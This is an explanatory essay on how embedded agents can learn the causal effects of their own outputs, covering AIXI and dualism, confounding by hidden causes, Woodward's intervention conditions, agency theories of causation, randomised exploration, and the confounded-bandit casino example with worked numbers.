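# How embedded agents learn causal structure over their own inputs and outputs

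## Embedded agents, their inputs and outputs, and causal graphs

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on and reasons about. Robots and programs running on servers are embedded agents because the processes that produce their behaviour belong to the same world as the things they affect. Much of the formal theory of learning and decision instead describes agents that are outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels.

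The difference matters when an agent tries to learn which of its inputs causally depend on its outputs. An agent outside the world can treat each output as the start of a new causal chain, but an embedded agent's outputs have causes of their own, and those causes may also affect its inputs without going through its outputs.

An output here is a signal that a machine emits, and an input is a signal that it receives. An output is an action when we regard it as something the agent chooses, and an input is an observation when the agent uses it as evidence. The interface is the set of channels that carry inputs and outputs.

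### Alexei and Emmy

Introductions to embedded agency usually start with two characters from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can model the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game.

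Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change, and she has no function to feed with inputs. Which action she takes is "just another fact about the environment", like the position of a chair.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses "decoupled" for much the same idea. It also distinguishes an "environment", which excludes the agent, from a "universe", which includes it.

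### The standard loop and AIXI

Alexei's situation is the standard model of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses its next action based on the history so far. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* illustrates this loop with two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes, one for the agent and one for the environment. The machines share only two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes its replies on the other.

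AIXI, which Hutter (2012) defines in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, is the clearest example of a dualistic agent. AIXI starts without knowing its environment, so it considers every program q that could compute the environment's replies from AIXI's actions. It gives each program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length, so shorter programs count for more. It discards any program that conflicts with the history, averages over the rest, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. This definition is not a usable algorithm, because a computation can converge on AIXI's choice but there is no general way to tell when it has. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that an environment in this theory receives the actions as input and is not a joint probability distribution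 over actions and replies. AIXI therefore has no beliefs about where its own actions come from, although later variants do predict them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule that turns histories into actions.

### What fails for Emmy

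The loop rests on at least three assumptions that Emmy cannot make. The first fails because her outputs have causes in the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes the extreme case, an agent that the environment itself computes. In one example, the agent is a patch of cells in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by a simple local rule. The environment computes the agent's choices by updating that patch, so an event elsewhere on the grid can change the patch and therefore the choice.

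Emmy also has a problem if she is certain that she will not take action A. She cannot use ordinary conditional probability to work out what A would lead to, because P(B | A) is P(B and A) divided by P(A), and both are zero. Demski and Garrabrant use this division by zero to show that self-knowledge can make it harder to compare options. Alexei does not have this problem because his model of the game contains no facts about what he will press.

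Emmy's model of the world must also fit inside the world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They represent an agent as an automaton running on a finite part of an unbounded environment, with some cells for input, some for output and some for internal state. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends partly on its eight neighbours. However large the agent grows, the environment has greater capacity. This is a problem for causal learning because Emmy's picture of what causes what has to leave out most of the world, and anything she leaves out might be influencing both what she does and what she sees.

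Finally, no part of the world is labeled as Emmy. Every cell in the Game of Life follows the same rule, whether or not it belongs to an agent. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear soon after the two begin to interact, and they list where it lies as an open question raised by their framework. Demski and Garrabrant add that a large enough world may contain copies of the agent, which would make it unclear which outputs are "hers".

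The standard loop can still describe an embedded agent. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that it reappears when the cells that can influence the automaton's internal state, over some fixed number of steps, are exactly its input cells. The automaton then behaves like an ordinary agent in a partly observed environment. Alexei's channels are given, but saying that Emmy has such channels is a claim about the causal structure of her world, which may be true of one machine and false of another.

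### A machine with one output and one sensor

A machine with one binary output, A, and one sensor, S, is enough to show the causal problem. At each step, the machine either emits a signal or stays silent, and the sensor then reads on or off. A third variable, U, is a condition the machine does not observe, such as a fluctuation in the power supply that makes the machine more likely to emit the signal and the sensor more likely to read on.

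A causal graph represents such a system by drawing each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. The idea goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* names two works as particularly influential since: a book by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (2000) and one by Judea Pearl (2009). Causal models differ from purely statistical ones in that they also predict the effects of interventions. In the machine's graph three arrows may be present:

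- A → S, if the output affects the sensor
- U → A, if the hidden condition affects the output
- U → S, if the hidden condition affects the sensor

When U has arrows to both A and S, it is a common cause of the two, also called a confounder. A and S will then tend to be correlated even if the machine's output has no effect on its sensor.

Two probabilities come apart at this point. P(S | A) is the probability of a sensor reading among the occasions on which the machine happened to produce a certain output. P(S | do(A)) is the probability of that reading if something set the output to that value regardless of its usual causes. On the graph, Pearl's do-operator means cutting every arrow that points into A and leaving the rest alone, which, as *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) notes, is also the situation in a randomized experiment. Written out for the machine,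 the two quantities are:

P(S | A=a) = Σ_u P(S | a, u) · P(u | a)

P(S | do(A=a)) = Σ_u P(S | a, u) · P(u)

Both are averages over the possible states of U, and both use the same model of how the sensor responds to A and U. They differ only in the weights. In the first line, the machine's output A is evidence about U, so the weights shift towards the conditions that usually produce A. In the second line, something other than U fixed the output, so A gives no information about U and the weights don't change. By Bayes' rule, the shift multiplies each weight by P(a | u)/P(a), and *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) uses this factor to compare the two expressions. If U has no influence on A, the factor equals one and the two probabilities are equal.

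The difference between observing an output and forcing it can account for the entire apparent effect. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through this extreme case, which applies directly here. Suppose A and S both copy U, with no arrow from A to S. The sensor reads on whenever the machine emits its signal, so P(S=on | A=on) is 1. Forcing the output on doesn't change the sensor, so P(S=on | do(A=on)) is the probability that U is on. A machine that mistook the first quantity for the second would conclude that it had complete control over a sensor it cannot affect.

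### Where embeddedness enters the graph

The arrow U → A marks the difference between Emmy and Alexei. Alexei's actions also have causes, because he reacts to what he sees on the screen. Within the loop, those causes reach him through his observations, so they are already in his history, and he can allow for them by comparing occasions with the same history.

*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, states the condition formally as an assumption of "no hidden action confounding". In its graph, the only arrow into the robot's action comes from the recorded history. Other physical properties of the scene may be hidden from the robot, but given the history, the action carries no further information about them. The probability of the next state given the history and an action therefore equals its probability given the same history when the action is set by intervention.

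For an embedded agent, the assumption may well be false. A power fluctuation can change the machine's output without passing through its sensor, and then comparing matching histories will not remove the confounding. If the machine could measure U, it could calculate P(S | do(A)) from its records alone, using the second formula above. For cases where U is hidden, *WhatIf* lists other options: random exploration, logs of the normally unavailable inputs that influenced the action, extra assumptions about variables that stand in for the hidden one, or an explicit model of the confounding.

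### Why records alone leave several graphs open

A larger memory would not solve this. A machine with a perfect statistical model of its own outputs and the readings that follow them could compute P(S | A) exactly for every output it sometimes produces. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves a result of this form, and adds that whether the conditional probability has a causal meaning is a separate question. The machine's records contain no evidence about outputs it never produces.

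With U out of sight, at least these wirings fit a record in which A and S go together:

| Arrows present | Do A and S go together in the record? | Does setting A change S? |
|---|---|---|
| A → S | Yes | Yes |
| U → A and U → S | Yes | No |
| All three | Yes, unless the two routes happen to cancel | Yes |

An arrow from S to A would fit as well, but here the reading comes after the output, which rules out that arrow but not U. Time order is an example of the outside information that *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) recommends using to narrow down the possible graphs.

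Seeing U would help less than one might expect in drawing the graph from scratch. Causal discovery, the inference of graphs from data, often works by checking which variables are independent of which others, and different graphs can imply the same independences. The chain U → A → S, the same chain reversed, and the fork U ← A → S all imply that U and S are independent once A is known, so no test of independence can tell them apart. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that, among graphs that connect U and S only through A, the exception is U → A ← S, which implies different independences. If all three pairs are directly connected, as in the machine's full graph, there are no independences to test. Every way of pointing the arrows that avoids a cycle then fits equally well, unless one assumes something about the form of the influences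 or uses the order of events.

On average, few causal graphs share the same independences if there are no causal cycles, there are no hidden common causes, and all graphs are equally likely beforehand. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that relaxing any one of these conditions can make the expected number exponentially large. An embedded agent has little reason to assume there are no hidden common causes, because its model leaves out so much of the world.

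Acting is the obvious remedy. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that intervening on the world and watching the result makes causal learning far simpler than passive observation does, and that people learn this way. But an embedded machine can intervene only through its output, which may be an effect of U.

Three questions remain about the machine, and about embedded agents generally. The first is which events the agent causes and which merely happen when it acts. The second is which part of the world is the agent, and whether the machine's physical boundary can settle this. The third is how the agent represents itself, and whether it learns from experience which signals are its own or a designer fixes the answer in advance.

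## When a machine's output counts as an intervention

People and robots learn what their actions cause by acting. But under the do-operator, an intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, and every output of an embedded agent has causes. Taken literally, this definition seems to imply that embedded agents never intervene. Either some outputs count as interventions despite having causes, or agents can learn what their actions cause without fully meeting the definition.

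### Woodward's conditions

Judea Pearl's definition of an intervention can't be used to test whether a real machine's output counts as one, because it doesn't specify what sets the variable's value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls this a "setting intervention" and notes that the definition doesn't require a possible cause that could carry out the intervention. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) applies the do operator even to variables he classes as non-manipulable, such as race and cholesterol level.

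The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock instead put conditions on the thing that intervenes. Suppose the question is whether a machine's output A affects its sensor S, and let I be the event that fixes A. In the encyclopedia's statement of their view, I is an intervention on A with respect to S if it meets four conditions:

1. I is the only cause of A, so A's previous causes have lost their influence.
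2. I does not cause S by a route that bypasses A.
3. I does not itself result from anything that affects S by a route that bypasses A.
4. I leaves the other causes of S unchanged, except those on the path from I through A to S.

In the machine, the natural candidate for I is the command, the internal state that controls whether the output stage emits a signal. The conditions allow the command to have causes. The third restricts which causes it may have, and a command that results from the machine's program and clock could satisfy it.

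The first condition fails if a power fluctuation can trigger the signal without a command. Better shielding would prevent this. The second fails if computing the command heats the processor and the sensor is a thermometer. The encyclopedia's example of this failure is a drug trial in which being given the drug helps patients through a placebo effect, although the drug itself does nothing. Recovery is then correlated with taking the drug, even though the experimenter controlled who took it.

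The third condition fails if the power fluctuation reaches the controller and the sensor separately. It also fails when an agent responds sensibly to its surroundings. If an experimenter looks up the atmospheric pressure and sets a barometer's dial to match, the dial will still predict storms, even though a person moved it and it has no effect on the weather. Competent agents constantly have this problem, because the more closely their choices follow conditions in the world, the more those conditions confound the record of their inputs and outputs.

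The fourth condition overlaps with the second. If a robot can flash its lamp only while driving forward, its distance from the wall changes whenever it flashes the lamp, and a light sensor will respond to both the flash and the change in distance.

Only some outputs count as interventions, and whether one does can depend on the sensor. A command to flash a lamp may be an intervention with respect to a light sensor but not with respect to a thermometer beside the processor.

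Checking the conditions takes causal knowledge, which looks circular if the aim is to learn about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the circle is not vicious, because one needs to know how I relates to A and to the other causes of S, but not whether A affects S. That is a good answer for a scientist who already knows a lot about the apparatus, but less help to a machine that starts with no causal knowledge.

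### Defining causes by what an agent could do

Agency theories avoid the checklist by starting from action. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed the best-known version in 1993. On their view, A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They make this precise with the "agent probability" of B given A, which is the probability B would have if the agent freely chose to bring about A, with A's causal history starting from that act. If this probability is higher than B's ordinary probability, A causes B, and if the two are equal, the correlation between A and B is spurious.

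The barometer case counts against this. The experimenter who sets the dial to match the pressure acts freely in any usual sense, yet the dial still predicts the storm. One could require free acts to be uncorrelated with outside causes, but that requirement has little to do with freedom, as noted in the encyclopedia. The placebo case would remain a counterexample even then.

Critics also call the theory circular, because bringing something about is already a causal notion. Menzies and Price reply that people learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, much as they learn what "looks red" means from red samples. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, would now give up defining causation and instead explain why creatures in our situation came to use causal concepts. A theorist can describe those creatures in causal terms without circularity, provided the explanation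 doesn't require them to have had causal concepts already. They must be agents but need not think of themselves that way. This version suits a machine better, because a machine can emit signals and register the results before it has any representation of itself.

The other main charge is anthropocentrism. Friction between continental plates caused earthquakes long before there were people, and nobody can move a plate. Menzies and Price reply by comparing causation to colour. Sunsets were red before anyone saw them, because we apply our present concept of red to the past. For causes nobody can manipulate, they rely on a resemblance between the real plates and the models that seismologists can manipulate. Woodward objects that the resemblance must already be causal, because a small model can look right and still lack a process that matters at full scale. Price answers that Woodward also has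 to extend causal claims to places where nobody can intervene, such as the inside of the sun, and that the agency theorist can use any principle Woodward uses to do this. That seems right, but both still need such a principle.

Price does accept that causation depends on the agent in one respect. He argues that agents whose sense of time ran opposite to ours would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects, and that neither side would be mistaken.

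### A machine with a causal viewpoint

*Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* (Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel, 2021) answers the charge of anthropocentrism by using a machine as the agent. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) had already described this machine. It has sensors, actuators (the devices through which it acts on its surroundings), a memory that records what the sensors and actuators have done, and a component that learns. An external power source keeps it out of thermal equilibrium.

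Each time the actuator acts, the machine records the action and sends a copy of the record to an emulator, which predicts the next sensor reading. A comparator checks the prediction against the actual reading, and the emulator uses the result to adjust itself. The cycle repeats until the predictions meet a set standard. Evans and colleagues hold that the machine has then learned the causal relations between its actions and their effects. It has what Price calls a causal viewpoint, the combination of knowledge, ignorance and practical ability that a creature needs in order to use causal concepts.

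In a small example from Milburn and Shrapnel, a machine fires particles at a potential hill, an energy barrier that turns back slow particles and lets fast ones over. At first it emits slow and fast particles with equal probability. Its actuator record shows which kind it emitted, its sensor record shows whether the particle came back, and its learning part gets a reward for each return. The machine learns that slow particles come back and starts emitting almost only slow ones. An outside observer without access to the records would see only a change in heat flow, because fewer particles reach the absorber on the far side of the hill.

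The model depends on a physical asymmetry between actuators and sensors. An actuator does work on the world and loses free energy, the energy available for doing work. The world does work on a sensor, and the sensor's free energy rises. Both processes are irreversible, so the machine can act only towards the future and learn only about the past. This is why its causal model runs from what it can set to what it can detect. The difference between the two kinds of device is part of the design ("they are built that way", Milburn and Shrapnel write), so the machine never has to discover which of its channels are outputs.

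Machines with the same sensors, actuators and learning ability should arrive at the same causal relations, within some margin of error. Evans and colleagues take this agreement to be a kind of objectivity. This objectivity is limited, since a machine with only a light source and a light detector would miss anything that light does not reveal. They also accept that causal relations, on their account, still require some agent, though it need not be human.

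That answers the charge of anthropocentrism better than it explains interventions. The comparator tests only predictions, and predictions can be accurate even when the record is confounded. Suppose there were no hill, and a hidden condition both slowed the particles and put a mirror in their path. Slow particles would still come back and fast ones would still escape, so the emulator could meet its standard, but changing a particle's speed would not affect whether it returned. In the original example, the machine gets the right answer because its early emissions vary independently of everything else that affects whether a particle returns.

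### Taking action as basic

Jessica Taylor, a researcher in agent foundations, goes further than the agency theorists. She takes an agent's observations, computations and actions as basic and defines both causation and physics in terms of them. On her account, a causal claim gets its meaning from what an agent could do to refute it. An agent can test "if I take action A, I will then observe O" by taking A and checking whether O follows. For example, any agent that can strike a match can test the claim that striking the match will light it.

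The agent must then locate itself in the physics it has built up. Suppose it wonders whether it runs on a certain computer, C. It could refute the idea by finding a moment when C's input differed from its own observation, or C's output from its own action. This seems to lead to a paradox. An agent that knows a formula for its next action can refute the formula by doing something else, so it might seem able to refute the claim that it runs on C in the same way.

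Taylor's answer is that even a deterministic agent can treat its next action as open, because it cannot know the action before taking it. To find out what C does at step t, the agent has to work through C's first t steps, and by then step t has passed. A faster computer could run a copy of C and report the result early, but the report would be a new input to C, so the computer would have to work out how C responds to the report before choosing what to report. Taylor does not claim to have proved the whole account consistent.

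This kind of openness is weaker than independence. Taylor's agent can adopt any policy to test a claim, but if hidden conditions influence which policy it adopts, its tests no longer separate causes from coincidences. For example, if a power fluctuation drives both a machine's output and its sensor, the machine emits a signal only during a fluctuation. The claim "if I emit a signal, the sensor will read on" then passes every test, even if the signal has no effect on the sensor.

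### Choices evaluated as uncaused

Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, finds a related assumption in how people ordinarily evaluate choices. Jack can get to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody would recommend the limousine on the grounds that he would be rich if he took it. When we evaluate an option, we consider what would follow from it and ignore what would have led to it, as if the choice were an intervention with no causes. This is puzzling because we know that choices have causes.

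Determinism makes the puzzle harder. Jocasta believes that the universe obeys certain deterministic laws, and when someone asks her whether it does, she truthfully says yes. To judge her answer, we must compare it with the answer "no". If we hold both the past and the laws fixed, she could not have said "no". If we let the laws differ, "no" would have been true, so the wrong answer looks as good as the right one. If we let the past differ instead, the same problem arises when the question is about a past event.

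To solve this, Schwarz considers how one would design a robot. He gives it a set of basic motor commands, X1, X2 and so on, and a database of their likely effects, but not their causes. X2 normally raises the left arm, but if a wall is in the way, it presses the arm against the wall. A robot that also reasoned backwards from commands to their causes might choose a command because it indicated a more pleasant past, which would be useless, since the robot cannot change the past. In the robot's own model, its commands are therefore interventions from outside. Schwarz regards this as a fiction, because each command is really a signal with ordinary causes travelling down a wire. He doubts that any replacement would be both accurate and workable.

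Price describes deliberation similarly. An agent divides the world into what it takes as fixed and what it takes as open to choice, and its current choice cannot be in both groups.

Pearl's 2009 book distinguishes acts from actions. An act is behaviour seen from outside. An observer can predict it from its causes, and it is evidence about them. An action is an option seen from inside, while the agent is deliberating, and the do-operator represents it. An action becomes an act once the agent carries it out.

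An agent's records therefore contain acts, even if it thought of them as actions at the time. When Schwarz's robot chooses a command, it can leave out the command's causes. When it works out from its records what X2 does, leaving them out is safe only if whatever prompted X2 in the past had no separate effect on the results. Schwarz suggests that the robot could pick commands at random early in its life and observe what happens, and this would make the omission harmless. (Whether an agent should also revise its beliefs in light of its own choices is a further question.)

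### From motor commands to targeted changes

Even a command with suitable causes may not be an intervention on the variable the agent cares about. *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* (Lansdell, 2020) points out that an agent in a physical environment usually has actions like moving a limb or taking a step, rather than actions of the form "intervene on X". Such a movement often changes several things at once, including the agent's position, its view and whatever it touches, which violates Woodward's fourth condition. The agent has to learn which sequences of movements change only one thing.

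Lansdell first gave a neural network an easier problem, in which interventions were available directly. Three variables flashed on and off in one of two patterns. In the first, each variable passed its state to the next, so the third copied the second after one step. In the second, the third variable ignored the second and copied the first after two steps. With suitable settings, the two patterns look the same to a passive observer. Switching on the second variable distinguishes them, because the third follows it only in the first pattern. The network learned to identify the right pattern after a few thousand trials, whether it chose the interventions itself or saw interventions it had not chosen.

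He then removed the direct interventions. The new task was an escape room, a five-by-five grid with a button on each of three walls and a door in the fourth. Only one button opened the door, and that button changed from trial to trial. For 20 steps, a white object bounced between the buttons while the agent's actions did nothing. The agent then had 10 steps to move its grey object to the correct button and out through the door, too few to try every button. After about 200,000 trials, the agent succeeded most of the time.

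The agent had to learn that a series of its own steps, ending at the button, would do what the white object had done. Copying the white object's path would not have worked. This is a real but modest step from movements to interventions, since the grid was tiny and training was long. Lansdell also says he did not test whether the agent could divide its surroundings into objects and learn to manipulate each one separately.

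### A condition that suffices for learning

An agent can learn the effect of an output without meeting all of Woodward's conditions. It is enough that the output is independent of the other causes of the observation, given what the agent knows. Let K be what the agent knows before it acts, and let U now stand for all the other causes of the sensor reading S. The condition is:

P(u | a, k) = P(u | k)

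This is the assumption of no hidden action confounding from *WhatIf*, with the agent's knowledge in place of the recorded history. The agent's records then give the same answer as an intervention would:

P(S | a, k) = Σ_u P(S | a, u, k) · P(u | k) = P(S | do(a), k)

The condition is close to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's charitable reading of Menzies and Price. In that reading, the experimenter sets the barometer's dial independently of the pressure, perhaps by consulting a randomising device.

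Under this condition, the output may have any number of causes, and they may determine it completely. Suppose a power fluctuation is present half the time, and the sensor responds exactly when it is present. If the machine emits its signal 90% of the time when there is a fluctuation and 10% of the time when there isn't, the sensor will respond 90% of the times the machine emits, although the signal has no effect. Now suppose the machine instead emits according to a list stored at the factory, which is unrelated to the power supply. The figure drops to 50%, the same as when the machine is silent. The list determines every output, but the machine can still learn from these outputs that its signal has no effect.

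The output and the sensor may also share causes if the agent can measure them, as a machine with a voltmeter on its power supply could. But the output must still vary while those causes stay the same. An experimenter who always matches the dial to the pressure never sees two settings at the same pressure, so knowing the pressure won't help separate its effect from the dial's.

In cases like the placebo, the command affects the sensor by a route that bypasses the signal, so the agent cannot learn the effect of the signal alone. It can instead learn the total effect of issuing the command, provided the command itself meets the condition. For many purposes the total effect is more useful to know, since the agent chooses between commands.

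## How an agent can tell its own effects from coincidences

An agent can learn what its outputs cause if, given what it knows, those outputs are independent of everything else that affects its sensor. It can achieve this independence by changing how it chooses its outputs or by recording more about why it chose them. A small numerical example shows how each method works and how wrong an agent can be without them.

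### A signal with no effect

In the earlier example of the machine with the hidden power fluctuation, suppose U is 1 during a fluctuation and 0 otherwise, with equal probability. The machine emits its signal (A=1) with probability 0.9 if U=1 and 0.1 if U=0. The sensor reads "on" (S=1) with probability 0.8 if U=1 and 0.2 if U=0, whether or not the machine emits its signal, so the signal has no effect on the sensor.

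Over 1,000 steps, the average counts are:

| Fluctuation (U) | Output (A) | Steps | Steps with the sensor on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 360 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 90 |

The machine sees only the last three columns, and it cannot separate the rows by U. It emits on 500 steps, and the sensor reads on in 370 of them. It stays silent on the other 500, and the sensor reads on in 130 of those. By Bayes' rule, a fluctuation is present on 90% of the steps with a signal and 10% of the steps without one, which gives the same rates:

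P(S=1 | A=1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(S=1 | A=0) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

If something forces the output, both states of U keep their original weight of one half. For either value of A:

P(S=1 | do(A)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

The signal therefore appears to raise the chance of an "on" reading by 48 percentage points when it really does nothing.

### Choosing by an internal coin

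The machine can address this by flipping an internal coin to choose its output on some steps. If the flips are independent of U, a fluctuation is equally likely whether the machine sends the signal or stays silent, so the sensor is on half the time in both cases. After n flips, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of about 1/√n. Chance would rarely produce a difference larger than 0.2 in 100 flips, so 100 coin flips are enough for the machine to safely reject an effect of 0.48.

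The machine has to mark the steps on which the coin chose and analyse them separately. If the coin chooses on a tenth of the steps and the machine pools all its records, the two rates are 0.716 and 0.284, almost as misleading as before. In general, if the coin chooses on a fraction r of steps, the gap in the pooled record is 0.48 × (1 − r), so occasional exploration helps little unless the agent keeps track of which actions were exploratory.

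The coin can be deterministic, like the list stored at the factory, so a pseudo-random number generator will normally do. A hardware generator that draws noise from the machine's own power supply could be worse, because it might let U influence the output directly. An embedded agent's coin is also part of the world, so its independence is an assumption about how that world works.

People use a version of this remedy without noticing. If you see a switch and a light change together, you might suspect that another person is controlling both. *Causality in the human niche* points out that this suspicion goes away when you flip the switch yourself and the light comes on, because you picked an effectively random moment that no timer would match. You could still worry that the environment is manipulating your choices. According to the paper, this worry is mathematically sound, but such environments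 are rare.

Random actions also give an agent more varied data to learn from. In *Ego-Foresight*, Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict how a robot would look in future camera frames, given a few earlier frames and the robot's planned actions. When the robot pursued rewards from the start, its movements were too similar for the network to learn how commands related to appearance, so they began training with 25,000 steps of random actions. Their aim was variety, but actions that a computer draws at random normally remove confounding too.

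### Recording the inclination

Random actions can have bad consequences, and the machine may be able to learn from its ordinary choices instead if it records its inclination, I, before each action. Suppose that U influences I, so that I=1 on 90% of steps with a fluctuation and 10% of the others, and that U affects the output only through I. The machine usually follows its inclination but sometimes overrides it for reasons unrelated to U.

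Among the steps on which the machine was inclined to emit, a fluctuation is present 90% of the time, so the sensor reads on at a rate of 0.74. This rate is the same whether the machine went on to emit or stayed silent. Among the steps on which it was inclined to stay silent, the rate is 0.26, again whatever it did. Comparing outputs within each group shows that the signal makes no difference. To get the overall effect, the machine averages the groups according to how often each occurs:

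P(S=1 | do(A=a)) = Σ_i P(S=1 | a, i) · P(i) = 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.5

U influences the output only through the inclination, so the machine removes that influence by comparing steps with the same inclination, without measuring U.

This adjustment fails if the machine always does what it is inclined to do. It then never stays silent when inclined to emit, so it has no steps from which to estimate P(S=1 | A=0, I=1). Because I and A are always equal, recording I adds nothing. The machine cannot tell whether the signal turns the sensor on or whether the sensor just tends to be on when the machine is inclined to emit. The adjustment requires what statisticians call positivity, which means that every action has some chance of occurring in every group. An agent that always does the opposite of what it is inclined to do also violates this requirement.

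Adjustment also fails if U can affect the output after the machine records its inclination. Suppose a fair coin sets the inclination, but a fluctuation always triggers the signal. When the machine is inclined to stay silent, it now emits exactly when there is a fluctuation. In these cases, the sensor reads "on" at a rate of 0.8 after a signal and 0.2 after silence. The unadjusted rates are 0.6 and 0.2, so the adjustment makes the apparent effect larger.

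To adjust for its inclinations, a machine must sometimes act against them. It can do this by noting what it was about to do and then, on some steps, choosing its output signal at random instead. Because it has noted its inclination, it can learn the signal's effect separately for each inclination, which it couldn't do from the random choices alone.

### A casino that exploits inclinations

Separate estimates matter when the best action depends on the hidden cause. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows this with a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and sees only the payout from the one it picked. In the paper's example, the arms are two slot machines in a casino, M1 and M2.

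Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights are blinking half the time. Together these facts determine which machine a gambler naturally picks, though the gamblers don't know it. The casino does know, and its machines can detect drunkenness, so it sets the chances of winning as follows:

| Gambler | Lights | Natural choice | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
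| Sober | Off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, and those who choose at random win 30%. Gamblers who always choose against their inclination would win 45% of the time, which is the average of the remaining four entries.

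The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors check this by sending random players to random machines, and the casino passes. M1 pays as well as M2 in both the inspectors' data and ordinary gamblers' records, so an algorithm that looks for the machine with the higher average payout won't find one.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose that the agent ask a more specific question. If x is the machine it is inclined to play, it should choose the machine a with the highest value of

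E(Y_{X=a} | X=x)

Here, Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expression is the expected payout from playing a when the agent was inclined to play x. They call this rule the regret decision criterion. To estimate these payouts, they interrupt the agent just before it acts, record the action it intended, and randomise the actual action among occasions with the same intention. Records of gamblers who followed their inclinations already give the payouts for cases where a and x match, so the agent only has to learn the payouts for cases where they differ.

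They tested the idea in simulations of 1,000 choices each, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. All the players used forms of Thompson sampling, an algorithm that picks each option about as often as its current beliefs make that option likely to be the best. They measured cumulative regret, which is how much less a player could expect to win than one who could see the hidden conditions. The standard algorithm, which ignored inclinations, had an average regret of about 150, the same as choosing at random, which loses 0.15 per choice. A version that took its inclination into account reduced this to about 11. A version that also started from the records of ordinary gamblers, and favoured whichever machine looked better early on, reduced it to about 1.

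With a second set of payouts, the two kinds of data favored different machines. Gamblers who followed their inclination won 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, but those assigned a machine at random won 35% on M1 and 37.5% on M2. The best policy was again to go against the inclination, which won 45% of the time on average. The three algorithms had regrets of about 84, 13 and 5.

Most of the improvement came from using the inclination at all. This was easy in the simulation because the agent received its inclination as a clean variable. A real agent would have to detect its inclination before acting, without changing it in the process. An agent that settled on always going against its inclination would also stop learning what happens when it follows it, so it might not notice if the casino changed its payouts.

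### Delay, feedback and other agents

Delay, like confounding, can cause an agent to misjudge its effects. Suppose an agent emits a signal on every other step, and each signal turns the sensor on one step late. The sensor then reads on after every silent step and off after every signal. If the agent compares each output with the next reading, it will conclude that silence turns the sensor on.

A longer record of this pattern would not show which output affects the reading, because each output is perfectly predictable from the one before. If coin flips determine the outputs instead, the machine can compare each reading with the output one step back, two steps back and so on, and only the output that affects the reading will correlate with it. The machine still has to look back far enough to cover the delay between an output and its effect.

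Feedback can make an effect look reversed. A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is cold, so the records show the heater running mostly in cold rooms. An agent that mistook this pattern for the heater's effect would conclude that heaters cool rooms. It should instead compare times when the room started at the same temperature, some with the heater on and some with it off. If the thermostat follows a strict rule, this comparison is impossible because the temperature always determines whether the heater is on. Adjusting for an inclination fails for the same reason when the inclination always determines the action.

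A causal graph can represent feedback by giving each variable a separate node at each time step, so that a reading affects the next output, which affects a later reading. *Causality in the human niche* describes this "unrolling" as cumbersome because people reason about causes on many timescales at once. Someone can predict that the next domino will fall, or that the whole chain will, without working through every collision.

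Other agents can create the same patterns. If a person sees the machine's signal and responds by switching on a light, the signal causes the reading, but only as long as the person cooperates. If the person predicts the signal and switches on the light beforehand, the reading will correlate with the signal but not be caused by it. The machine can detect this by choosing its signal with an internal coin flip, unless the person can predict the coin flip too.

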